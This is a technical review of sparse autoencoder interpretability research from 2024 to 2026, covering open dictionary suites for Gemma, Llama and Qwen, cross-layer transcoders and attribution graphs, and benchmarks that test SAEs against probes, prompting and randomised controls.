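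## Covering a whole model: open dictionaries and dictionaries that span layers, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI did not release the weights of their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, so outside researchers could not use them. Each company's dictionaries also covered only one layer, which is not enough to follow a computation through a model. Since August 2024 other groups have worked on both problems, mostly with smaller models whose weights anyone can download.

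### Open suites for Gemma, Llama and Qwen

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) covers every layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B models and three layers of the 27B model. Each layer of the two smaller models has JumpReLU SAEs trained on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The main release has more than 400 dictionaries and over 30 million latents, although many latents probably duplicate one another. The total rises to more than 2,000 dictionaries when versions that differ only in sparsity are included.

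Handling the data was a large part of the work. Each activation of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 four-byte numbers, so 8 billion activations from one place in the model take up about 100 tebibytes. Training a single SAE at full speed requires reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk. The group stored the activations anyway, because keeping them for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as running Gemma again. Training jobs that used the same activations shared one stream of data.

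He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained 256 dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, at four positions in each of 32 layers and at two widths. They used TopK, lowering the number of active latents, k, from 4,096 to 50 over the first tenth of each training run. Dead latents were rarely a problem, so they left out the auxiliary loss that Gao's group had needed. After training, they replaced TopK with a fixed threshold so that the number of active latents could vary between tokens.

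In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* extended coverage to every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) changed the training to use nested (Matryoshka) dictionaries and to penalise latents that fire too often. For a few dictionaries, they also added a short final stage that penalises changes in the model's predictions as well as reconstruction error.

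The Qwen team followed in May 2026 with *Qwen-Scope*, which covers seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, two of them with a mixture-of-experts design. The suite contains 544 dictionaries, which cover every layer of every model at two settings.

| Suite | Models | Layers | Widths | L0 | Training data and scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 2B, 9B, 27B | All for 2B and 9B, 3 of 46 for 27B | 16K to 1M | Several levels per site | 4 to 16 billion tokens per dictionary, over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, about 20 pebibytes of activations |
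| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | All 32 | 32K and 128K | 50 | Public SlimPajama text, up to 1,024 tokens per document |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3 270M to 27B | All | 16K and 256K, up to 1M at four layers | 10 to 150 | About 110 petabytes of data, over 1 trillion SAE parameters |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Seven models, 1.7B to 35B | All | 32K to 128K | 50 or 100 | Qwen's own pretraining data |

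Gemma Scope 2 required about five times as much storage as its predecessor. Few university groups could afford this, but they can now use the released dictionaries without training their own. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026), for example, compares seven models using public dictionaries for GPT-2 small, Pythia, Gemma 3, Mistral and Llama.

The dictionaries work less well on text unlike their training data. Gemma Scope's dictionaries did worst on a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings, and Lieberum and colleagues attributed this to the mostly English training text. On documents of 8,192 tokens, eight times the length used in training, Llama Scope's reconstruction error rose by 12 per cent and its L0 rose from 50 to 55. He and colleagues also examined a sample of Llama Scope's latents, looking only at each one's strongest activations,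 and still found about 10 per cent uninterpretable.

### What changes with depth

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared Gemma Scope and Llama Scope latents at every depth using the weights alone. A latent's encoder direction shows which input tokens tend to switch it on, and its decoder direction shows which output tokens it promotes. They counted a latent as semantic if either list of tokens formed a coherent group, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled".

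In Llama 3.1 8B, latents tied to input tokens were common in the early layers and negligible after the first third of the model. The share of latents that promote a coherent group of output tokens rose from almost zero in the first layers to over half in the last. In Gemma 2, which uses the same table of vectors for input and output tokens, this share was high at both ends and lower in the middle. The exact percentages depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose, but moderate changes to them left these patterns largely intact.

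They also checked the labels by ablation, pairing each semantic latent with a non-semantic one of similar strength that fired on the same token. Removing the semantic latent had the larger effect on the score of its top output token in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the model and layer. Many of the remaining latents have no clear link to any token. Some of them influence which tokens the next layer's attention heads attend to, which is easy to miss when researchers label a latent by reading the text it fires on.

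### From a base model to its chat version

Most of these dictionaries are for base models, which only continue text. Chat models are base models trained further on conversations. If each chat version needed its own dictionaries, covering a model family would require training at least twice as many.

Lieberum and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 9B. They trained some dictionaries directly on the chat model, had it write 1,024 responses, and replaced its activations with reconstructions from either these dictionaries or the base model's. The base model's dictionaries increased the prediction loss only slightly more than the chat model's did, but they explained less of the variance in the activations. The group suggested that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, and adds some new ones that matter little for predicting the next token.

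Llama Scope also transferred well to the chat model, except at the last layer. At layer 15, reconstructions from a wide dictionary increased the base model's loss by 0.162 on ordinary text and the chat model's loss by 0.090 on conversations. He et al. warned that the smaller increase doesn't mean the dictionary suits the chat model better, because predictions on conversations may be harder to disturb.

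The company Goodfire reached a less favourable conclusion when it built a tool for steering Llama 3 8B's chat version. According to Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, dictionaries trained on a non-chat model or on web text contained interesting latents but transferred less well to chat applications. Goodfire suspected that many latents that control the style of a response fire on the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation, which web text lacks. It trained its SAE on a million real conversations instead. (It withdrew the demonstration and its programming interface in February 2026.)

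Goodfire gave no figures, but its account is compatible with the other two. Average loss counts every token equally, so a dictionary can score well while missing a few latents that determine whether the model refuses or what tone it takes. This matters for studies such as *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), which applied Gemma Scope's base dictionaries to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B because the earlier tests had gone well. Chat training is meant to change safety behaviour, among other things, and low average loss is weak evidence that a base dictionary captures that behaviour.

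For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall's group compromised by taking each base model dictionary and continuing to train it on the chat model's own responses to users' prompts. This took less compute than training new dictionaries from scratch, and it makes the base and chat versions easier to compare latent by latent.

*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) reports a reconstruction error of about 14 per cent for Gemma Scope 2 on two chat-tuned Gemma models, but about 34 per cent for Qwen-Scope at layer 31 of Qwen3-8B, even though the researchers chose that layer from four by its reconstruction error. Qwen-Scope's dictionaries for Qwen3-8B come from the base version, and this mismatch may explain part of the gap. The models and dictionary designs also differ, so the gap doesn't show which suite is better.

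### One dictionary for several models

A dictionary can transfer to a model's chat version, but a new model family usually requires training a new dictionary and labelling every latent again. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the relabelling by training one set of latents for four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families.

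1. They cut each text into stretches that end at the same place for all four tokenizers, and took each model's activation at the end of the stretch.
2. Each model's own encoder turned its activation into values for the shared latents.
3. Half of the time, the four models chose the active latents together. Each model's values counted equally, however large its activations were. The rest of the time, one randomly chosen model decided alone.
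4. Each model's own decoder had to reconstruct its activation from those latents, and also from the values that the other models had given them.

Letting one model select latents alone during training is useful because researchers usually want to study one model without running the other three. With only one model running, the shared dictionary explained 80.3 per cent of the variance on average, compared with 83.1 per cent for separate dictionaries, and recovered 95.7 per cent of the loss, compared with 96.3 per cent. When each model selected its own 128 latents for the same text, an average of 59 were common to all four.

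The models share only a numbered list of latents and their labels, because each model has its own direction for every latent. Adding a fifth model still requires training a new encoder and decoder, but not writing new labels. Ognev's group added several models this way. The chat version of Llama 3.2 1B reached 100.6 per cent of the explained variance of a dictionary trained for it alone, and Qwen3.5-2B, which has a different kind of attention in most layers, reached 97.2 per cent.

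Only 10.6 per cent of the shared labels passed the group's test for clarity. Separate dictionaries did no better, at 4.1 to 10.2 per cent, so the weakness lies in labelling generally. Labels that were clear for one model mostly remained clear for the others. But scores for whether steering a latent has the effect its label implies were low, and their correlation between models was only 0.37, compared with more than 0.9 for the measures of when a latent fires. A shared latent seems to fire in similar contexts across models without always having the same effect. All the models were small and the text was English, so it isn't known whether the approach would work for larger models or other languages.

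In *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026), Kim, Mun and Han translate the activations of different models into a common space and train a single SAE there, without labels for which model each activation came from. On matching inputs, any two models shared about 24 of their 32 active latents. Pairs that included OLMo, which was not used to train the SAE, shared about as many as the other pairs. This SAE uses one set of directions for every model, but it relies on accurate translation.

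### Why a dictionary for every layer is not enough

With a dictionary at every layer, a researcher can list what a model represents at each layer, but not see how the latents at one layer produce those at the next. A single layer's dictionary may also miss part of a feature that the model builds up over several layers. Goodfire suspected this after finding that some latents steered Llama reliably while very similar ones had almost no effect. If later layers add to a feature after the SAE reads it, steering changes only part of that feature.

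In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained one SAE on residual stream activations from every layer, treating each layer's activation as a separate example. A latent then has the same meaning wherever it fires, so there is no need to match latents between dictionaries. Because the residual stream carries information forward, they expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on. Latents did fire at several layers over many tokens, but on any one token a latent was often active at only one layer, which varied from token to token.

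Even when layers share a dictionary, a feature that persists across them may look like a series of different latents. Larger models showed more overlap between layers. This design still describes only activations and leaves out the MLPs and attention blocks that change them.

### Transcoders, crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

Tracing one latent's influence through an ordinary MLP is difficult because its neurons combine everything they receive. Suppose latents A and B are each either 0 or 1, and a neuron computes ReLU(A + B − 1). The neuron outputs 1 when both latents are 1 and 0 otherwise, so how much A contributes depends on B. A real MLP has thousands of such neurons, most of them polysemantic.

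A transcoder replaces the MLP with something easier to read. It has the same form as an SAE but learns to predict the MLP's output from its input:

L = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ(x)‖² + a sparsity penalty

Each latent now stands for a step in the computation, with an encoder direction that detects a pattern and a decoder direction that writes the result to the residual stream. If an earlier latent i has the value f_i and the direction d_i, and a later latent j has the encoder direction e_j, the direct contribution of i to j's reading is

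f_i (d_i · e_j)

This is a simple product, and contributions from different latents add up. For the sum to be exact, the researcher must also hold fixed the rescaling that the model applies before each block. The computation is still nonlinear, since latent j fires only if its total reading exceeds its threshold, but the threshold now belongs to a latent that a person may be able to label.

Part of an MLP's computation is close to linear. McDougall and colleagues therefore also trained skip transcoders, which add a linear map from input to output (W_skip x) so that the sparse latents only have to account for the rest.

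The other designs extend SAEs and transcoders across layers:

| Design | Reads | Reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | One activation | The same activation |
| Multi-layer SAE | The residual stream at one layer at a time | The same activation |
| Transcoder | The input to one MLP | That MLP's output |
| Crosscoder | Activations from several layers | The activations at all of those layers |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The inputs to the MLPs at every layer | The outputs of the MLPs at every layer |

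A crosscoder can represent a feature that persists through ten layers with one latent instead of ten. In the version that McDougall and colleagues trained, each latent reads from one layer and writes to that layer and later ones, so it can't use information from later layers to explain an earlier activation. Crosscoders can also read from two models, and researchers use them this way to find what fine-tuning has changed. A cross-layer transcoder applies the same idea to the MLPs. One latent can account for a result that several MLPs build up together, which shortens the chain of latents a researcher has to follow.

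### An attribution graph, step by step

In 2025, Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders to draw attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model. An attribution graph shows how the active latents on one prompt contribute to one another and to the next token. To draw one:

1. Run the model on the prompt, and record where each attention head looks and the rescaling before each block.
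2. Replace every MLP with the transcoder's prediction, and add back whatever the prediction missed as a fixed error term. The output is then identical to the original model's.
3. Calculate the direct contribution of every active latent to every later one and to the score of the output token.
4. Starting from the output, keep the largest contributions and discard the rest.

One of Anthropic's prompts requires the capital of the state containing Dallas. The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic for a question of this kind. Suppose a latent for Texas is active on the last token, and its reading is the sum of four parts:

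- a Dallas latent: 4 × 0.5 = 2.0
- a latent for the word "state": 3 × 0.2 = 0.6
- error terms from earlier layers: 0.9
- the encoder's bias: −0.5

The total is 3.0. The score of the answer "Austin" is also a sum:

- the Texas latent: 3 × 0.8 = 2.4
- a latent for capital cities: 2 × 0.6 = 1.2
- the Dallas latent directly: 4 × 0.1 = 0.4
- error terms: 0.5

The strongest path in this graph runs from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a weaker one runs directly from Dallas to Austin. In the Kobe Bryant experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton's group could list the latents that mattered at one layer. The graph also shows how latents are connected to each other.

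Some of the reasoning is missing from the graph, however. About a quarter of the positive contributions to the Texas latent come from unlabeled error terms, so if the step that identifies the state happened there, the graph would not show it. Leaving out the error terms doesn't solve this, because the transcoders alone form a different model, in which errors at one layer feed into the next and may change the answer.

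The graph also lacks an explanation of attention. The Dallas latent is on an earlier token, so an attention head must have copied its information to the last one. The factor of 0.5 includes this copying, but the graph includes the head's attention to "Dallas" as a given, without showing what caused it. This omission matters little for this question, but it would be serious for indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small, where much of the computation is attending to the right name.

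A transcoder can also match an MLP's output while computing it differently. Researchers therefore need to test a graph on the original model. If the path through Texas is real, replacing the Texas latent's contribution with one for California should make the model answer Sacramento. If the answer stays the same, the graph describes the transcoders rather than the model they replaced.

### The cost of spanning layers

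Cross-layer designs take a lot of computation and memory because each latent needs a separate decoder direction for every layer it writes to. If latents write to their own layer and all later ones, a model with 26 layers has 351 pairs of layers to connect, compared with 26 for ordinary transcoders. McDougall's group reduced the computation by skipping inactive latents, but still had to store the weights and split them across many devices.

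The group also tried to save training time by assembling each multi-layer dictionary from single-layer ones. The first attempt included the same concept many times. The group then worked upwards from the earliest layer, excluding the most similar latents in later layers each time it chose a latent.

Gemma Scope 2 has cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For each of the 4B, 12B and 27B models, it has a crosscoder that spans four layers and a separate transcoder for each layer. Researchers can still use the separate transcoders to trace a computation through the larger models, but a feature that several layers build together will appear as several latents in the graph.

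## Tests against simpler methods: what the benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 found

Until 2024, researchers judged sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mainly by whether people could make sense of the latents and how accurately the SAE reconstructed activations. In 2025, several groups began testing whether SAEs do any practical job better than simpler tools. Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check an SAE against, so practical use offers indirect evidence. If an SAE splits activations into the concepts a model uses, it should help with tasks that depend on those concepts. The simpler tools also take much less compute. Researchers can train a linear probe on a few hundred labelled examples, while Gemma Scope used more than a fifth of the compute that trained GPT-3.

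### Steering towards a named concept

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs and about ten other methods on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. At each of four layers, they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly represented it. They also collected 144 training examples per concept. Half were responses that GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept, and half were the Gemma model's ordinary responses.

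The simplest competing method, difference in means, steers a model with the average activation on responses that contain the concept minus the average on ordinary responses. Templeton's group had tried it with only one or two examples per concept.

A language model gave each steered response three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any is zero. For detection, the methods had to tell passages with the concept from passages without it. This was measured by AUC, the probability that a method scores a random passage with the concept above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

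| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
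| Word counts | not tested | 0.914 |

A response scores either 0 or at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at least five in six responses steered with an SAE latent failed completely on one of the three criteria. Difference in means did better than SAE latents on about 60 per cent of concepts but also failed at least three-quarters of the time. Prompting and fine-tuning outperformed nearly every method that adds a direction to the activations, and by a larger margin than difference in means outperformed SAE latents. ReFT-r1, which Wu's group devised, came closest to matching prompting and fine-tuning.

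Bad labels explain much of the SAEs' poor detection. The group acknowledged that Neuronpedia's labels lean towards single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. When it ignored the labels and chose the latent that best separated the training examples, AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionaries did contain latents that could detect the concepts. But counting words scored 0.914. The concepts in the generated passages could evidently be detected from vocabulary, so the task provides little evidence about whether a method can detect anything subtler.

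Choosing latents this way did not improve steering. Linear probes also detect concepts very well but steer worse than the SAEs. A direction that detects a concept does not necessarily make the model express it. Liu and Deng's study of decoder weights also suggests this, since many early-layer latents respond to particular input tokens without promoting any coherent group of output tokens.

Choosing latents better might therefore improve steering without changing the dictionary. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, report that SAEs come close to LoRA on AxBench when a supervised procedure selects and labels the latents. Even latents chosen using only the parts of the procedure that assess interpretability had a surprisingly strong effect on the labelled concept. They also found that steering may not require very sparse dictionaries.

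This is good evidence against the claim that SAE directions are inherently poor for steering, but weaker evidence against the claim that simpler methods suffice. LoRA itself scored 0.615 in the original tests, compared with 0.894 for prompting. Supervised selection also needs labelled data for each concept, which could instead be used to fine-tune the model or train a direction.

SAEs may be better suited to suppressing a concept than to adding one. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared SAE latents with the neurons of Gemma 2 2B and DeepSeek-R1 on five datasets. They measured how much the distribution of each latent or neuron's activations differed between concepts. If the distributions barely overlap, researchers can weaken that unit when one concept is present and leave it alone otherwise. Latents separated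 concepts better than neurons did and gave more precise control when partly suppressed. Using the distributions to decide how much to suppress removed concepts effectively, with the smallest increase in perplexity of the methods tested.

That result supports the original argument for SAEs, that latents are less polysemantic than neurons. It does not affect the AxBench comparison, because neurons were never the strongest alternative. Responding to AxBench would require comparing partial suppression of latents with prompting, fine-tuning or a direction learned from labelled examples.

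### Probing with scarce, skewed or wrong labels

Detection with little data looked like a more promising use. A Gemma 2 9B activation has thousands of entries, so a classifier trained on ten examples can easily pick up a coincidental pattern. A classifier restricted to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to do so. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on a front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another.

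1. They ran the model on each text and took the activation at the last token of layer 20.
2. They computed the Gemma Scope latents and kept the 16 or 128 whose average values differed most between the two classes.
3. They trained a logistic regression on those latents.
4. They trained five standard kinds of classifier on the activations themselves.
5. They picked the best classifier on validation data, once with the SAE classifiers among the candidates and once without, and compared the two picks on test data.

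The last step guards against counting lucky wins as success. With so many tasks and several dictionaries, some SAE classifier is bound to win on some test sets by chance, but a person building a detector has to choose before seeing the test data.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The group then varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 per cent. Adding SAEs did not meaningfully improve average performance at any setting. The researchers also flipped up to half of the labels to simulate labelling errors. Because this made the validation data unreliable, they compared one SAE classifier directly with logistic regression, and the SAE classifier did worse on average.

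SAE classifiers also tended to do worse on eight tasks where the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. One task was to recognise sentences containing "living room". A single latent, labelled as mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 after translation into French. The group also tried the phrase in 15 other languages. The latent was most active on the English version and did not fire on the French at all. Its label was accurate for the English text the label's author would have seen, but broader than what the latent detects. Anthropic's Golden Gate latent, by contrast, had fired on the bridge in several languages.

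Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that SAE classifiers slightly outperformed ordinary ones on one dataset when they used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, the share of tasks on which SAEs won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. They then let the ordinary classifiers combine information from several tokens too, and the share fell to 8.7 per cent. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the group says that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once it looked hard for a strong alternative, even though it had wanted SAEs to win.

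Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared SAEs with linear probes for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. The linear probes did better and needed little compute. Because of this and parallel work, the team gave fundamental SAE research lower priority for the time being.

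A team member later said the decision also rested on failures in several other applications, the accumulated faults of SAEs, and the few successes, which seemed niche or contrived. The team had developed the Gated and JumpReLU designs and released Gemma Scope, so it had reason to want a better result. But the DeepMind report and the 113-task study are not fully independent, because they share authors, including Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda. DeepMind released the larger Gemma Scope 2 nine months later, so it had not abandoned the method.

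### Finding known concepts and discovering unknown ones

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, disputed what these experiments show about SAEs. In his view, they test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. Even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly, that could be false, and a classifier restricted to a few of its latents might generalise no better than one trained on the whole activation.

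Another participant in the discussion added that an SAE computes its latents from the activation and loses some information in the process. Given clean labelled examples, a probe on the original activation is close to the ideal tool. The model's concepts may also differ from the benchmark's. For example, a model could have a concept that overlaps almost completely with what a benchmark calls harmful intent. An SAE that found the model's concept would score lower than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels, but researchers would learn more about the model from it.

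One of DeepMind's authors accepted part of this. He wrote that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but that the large gap suggested either the dictionary had not found the right concept or the model had no such concept.

Marks's objection weakens the argument that an SAE has the wrong features because it loses to a probe. But the objection doesn't explain the living-room latent, which fails SAE researchers' own standard because it doesn't fire on some text that matches its label.

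The argument that SAEs are better suited to discovery is stronger. A probe can detect only a concept that somebody has already labelled, whereas an SAE's dictionary may include concepts nobody thought of. Kantamneni and colleagues found two examples in their own datasets.

One dataset was CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A sparse autoencoder latent that fired on ungrammatical text also fired on many sentences labelled grammatical, most of which contained grammatical errors. The majority vote of three language models differed from the original label on a quarter of 1,000 sentences. On those sentences, the single latent agreed with the vote much more often than logistic regression did. This may be partly because one latent cannot be fitted closely to bad labels. Over the whole test set, the latent and logistic regression were about equally accurate.

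The other dataset contained text by people and by ChatGPT. The best latent had an AUC of 0.82 and fired mainly on full stops. This led the group to notice that the ChatGPT texts usually ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. A detector trained on this data could score well without learning anything about how ChatGPT writes.

Logistic regression could have exposed the fault in both cases. Where it disagreed with the CoLA labels, the labels were mostly wrong, and when the researchers ran the other classifier over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. But they thought to run this test only after the latents had revealed the problem. The examples show that SAEs can be a convenient source of hypotheses, but not that they find things other methods miss. A classifier also gives researchers only one direction to inspect, while an SAE splits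 the same information into several latents that they can examine separately.

Marks attributed only about 35 per cent of the expected value of interpretability to discovering unanticipated problems. He thought more of it came from removing a known problem when no data isolates it. For example, a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies may rely on gender because nearly all the nurses in its training data are women. Someone who can read latent labels can switch off the gender latents without any examples labelled by gender, as Marks and others showed in 2024. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, and Marks said this had lowered his confidence that the method would work on harder cases. The argument still holds for cues that no word list can capture, but it needs a demonstration on such a case.

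### Better reconstructions, worse separation

Switching off the gender latents works only if a dictionary keeps gender separate from everything else. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made this separation one of the tests in *SAEBench*, a standard benchmark. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on the same data in the same order, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and scored them on eight measures. These include loss recovered, automated interpretation, absorption, the removal of dangerous biological knowledge, and single-latent probing, which measures how well one latent can classify a concept.

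Spurious correlation removal is a score based on the biography example. The researchers train a classifier on biographies where gender and profession are correlated, set a small number of gender-related latents to zero, and measure how much better the classifier then predicts profession. The test is demanding because if the dictionary spreads gender over hundreds of latents, zeroing twenty leaves most of the gender information in place.

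Another measure, RAVEL, tests whether one fact about an entity can be changed without changing related facts. The researchers copy selected latent values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris". Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

The dictionaries that reconstructed best often did not score best on these tests. With fewer than 100 active latents, BatchTopK reconstructed best and the nested Matryoshka design came fifth out of seven. But in the usual range of 40 to 200 active latents, Matryoshka dictionaries led on absorption, single-latent probing, RAVEL and both measures based on zeroing latents. Plain ReLU dictionaries, the worst at reconstruction, had the highest single-latent probing scores of all when more than 200 latents were active.

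Widening a dictionary also had mixed effects. Going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and label scores for every design, but absorption got worse, and in most designs removing a fixed number of latents became less effective at eliminating a spurious cue. Changing the number removed did not reverse this trend, so removing a smaller fraction of a larger dictionary does not fully explain it. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting is the cause. Matryoshka dictionaries mostly got better at eliminating the cue as they widened, and their absorption worsened only a little. Dictionaries of every width were trained on the same number of tokens, so the largest may have been undertrained.

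A researcher who looked only at reconstruction and label scores would therefore have concluded that widening the autoencoder had only benefits. The masked training of Narayanaswamy and colleagues shows that reconstruction can reveal little about how well an autoencoder separates concepts. For Pythia-160M with 160 active latents, masking raised explained variance only from 87.8 to 88.8 per cent, but it raised the score for removing spurious correlations from 8.4 to 20.2.

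SAEBench mainly ranks SAEs against one another, a narrower purpose than AxBench's. Simpler methods beat SAEs on several of its tasks. On RAVEL, for example, a supervised method reached 0.87, while the trained BatchTopK dictionaries in a later study scored 0.72 to 0.74 on the same model. But SAEs clearly beat individual coordinates of the residual stream at single-latent probing. The rankings also depended on the language model. Matryoshka SAEs had an advantage at removing spurious correlations on Gemma 2 2B but not on Pythia-160M, perhaps because the smaller model represents concepts such as professions less robustly.

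Newer designs have not yet changed the outcome of the probing tests. When Kantamneni's group ran its tasks on sparse autoencoders from SAEBench, newer designs did slightly better than older ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Random models and random dictionaries

An SAE can lose to a simpler method and still have found real features. A more basic criticism is that SAEs might score well without finding any. In the random-transformer study mentioned earlier, now titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed that this can happen with Pythia models whose weights they had randomised in several ways. They recommend running randomised controls routinely and measuring how abstract the latents are, as well as how easy they are to describe.

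Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B in four versions:

- a normal SAE
- a frozen decoder, whose directions stay at their random starting values while the encoder learns
- a frozen encoder, where each latent responds to a random direction, and only its threshold and decoder direction learn
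- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values

The soft-frozen SAE did nearly as well as the normally trained one. With JumpReLU and 160 active latents, it explained 79 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent for the normal SAE. With BatchTopK, its labels scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the normal SAE, and it equalled or exceeded the normal SAE on RAVEL.

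The directions in this version are only partly random, though, because training can turn each one by up to 37 degrees while keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's activations, the closest of 73,728 evenly scattered random directions would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.09 with a given concept. Turning that direction 37 degrees towards the concept raises the similarity to about 0.67. Training can therefore still point a soft-frozen latent roughly at the concept it has to represent.

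The fully frozen versions are a cleaner control, and most tests distinguished them from normal SAEs. They explained only 58 to 60 per cent of the variance. On RAVEL they scored about 0.57 to 0.63, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for normal SAEs. Only about 30 per cent of the frozen encoder's latents had label scores above 0.7. The exception was single-latent probing, where, with 225 active latents, the frozen decoder matched the normal SAE at 0.70 and the frozen encoder reached 0.65. In a dictionary this large, some latent will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

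Learning the directions and the encoder therefore matters, but less than the usual scores suggest. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves. Results on RAVEL or single-latent probing now need to be compared with a frozen control, because a score of 0.6 or 0.7 can look good even when a partly random dictionary would score nearly as high.

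They also repeated a 2022 test by Sharkey's group, in which an SAE has to recover directions that the researchers chose. The earlier tests had mostly used about twice as many directions as dimensions. This one used 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time on average, and each SAE had exactly 3,200 latents and the correct L0.

When all directions were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK found 3 of 3,200, while TopK found 99.9 per cent. When some directions were much rarer than others, as concepts in text are, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the directions and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

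The synthetic experiment is strong evidence that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right directions, but weaker evidence about the proportion of features that SAEs miss in real models. Korznikov's group argues that realistic data would only be harder, because real concepts are correlated and the synthetic ones were independent. But the synthetic task is harder in one respect. The number of active directions is a fifth of the number of dimensions, compared with 7 per cent for 160 active latents in Gemma 2 2B, and random directions overlap far more in 100 dimensions than in Gemma's 2,304. TopK's success with equally common directions also shows that the correct directions could be recovered, so the other designs failed because of how they were trained.

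### Different seeds and different widths

While training normal SAEs, Korznikov and colleagues noticed that the loss levels off early, when many decoder directions are still close to their random starting values. They suspect that an SAE reduces its error mostly by slightly adjusting its starting directions. This would help explain another criticism, from Paulo and Belrose's 2025 paper *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. If the final directions depend heavily on the starting ones, changing the random seed will change the dictionary.

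A latent that appears with only one training seed may still match a concept in the model, because the model may represent far more concepts than a dictionary has room for, and two training runs may pick up different ones. Anthropic's widest dictionary, for example, had latents for only some of London's boroughs. In that case, though, researchers cannot conclude that a model lacks a concept because the dictionary has no latent for it, or assume that the model makes a distinction because the dictionary splits it into two latents. Bricken's group had found substantial agreement between dictionaries for two separately trained one-layer transformers, but that comparison matched latents by when they fire, and latents can fire on the same text even when their directions differ.

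Dictionary width raises the same problem. In 2025, Leask and colleagues argued that SAEs do not find canonical units, meaning a single correct list of parts that any good dictionary would arrive at. Widening a dictionary splits existing latents, whereas if SAEs found canonical units, it would only add missing concepts. Work by Bussmann and others, which Karvonen and colleagues cite, suggests that even the direction of a single latent can break down into several narrower ones. Bricken's group had hoped that every width would give a usable description at some level of detail, but the SAEBench results show that width also affects how well a dictionary separates concepts and how much absorption it has.

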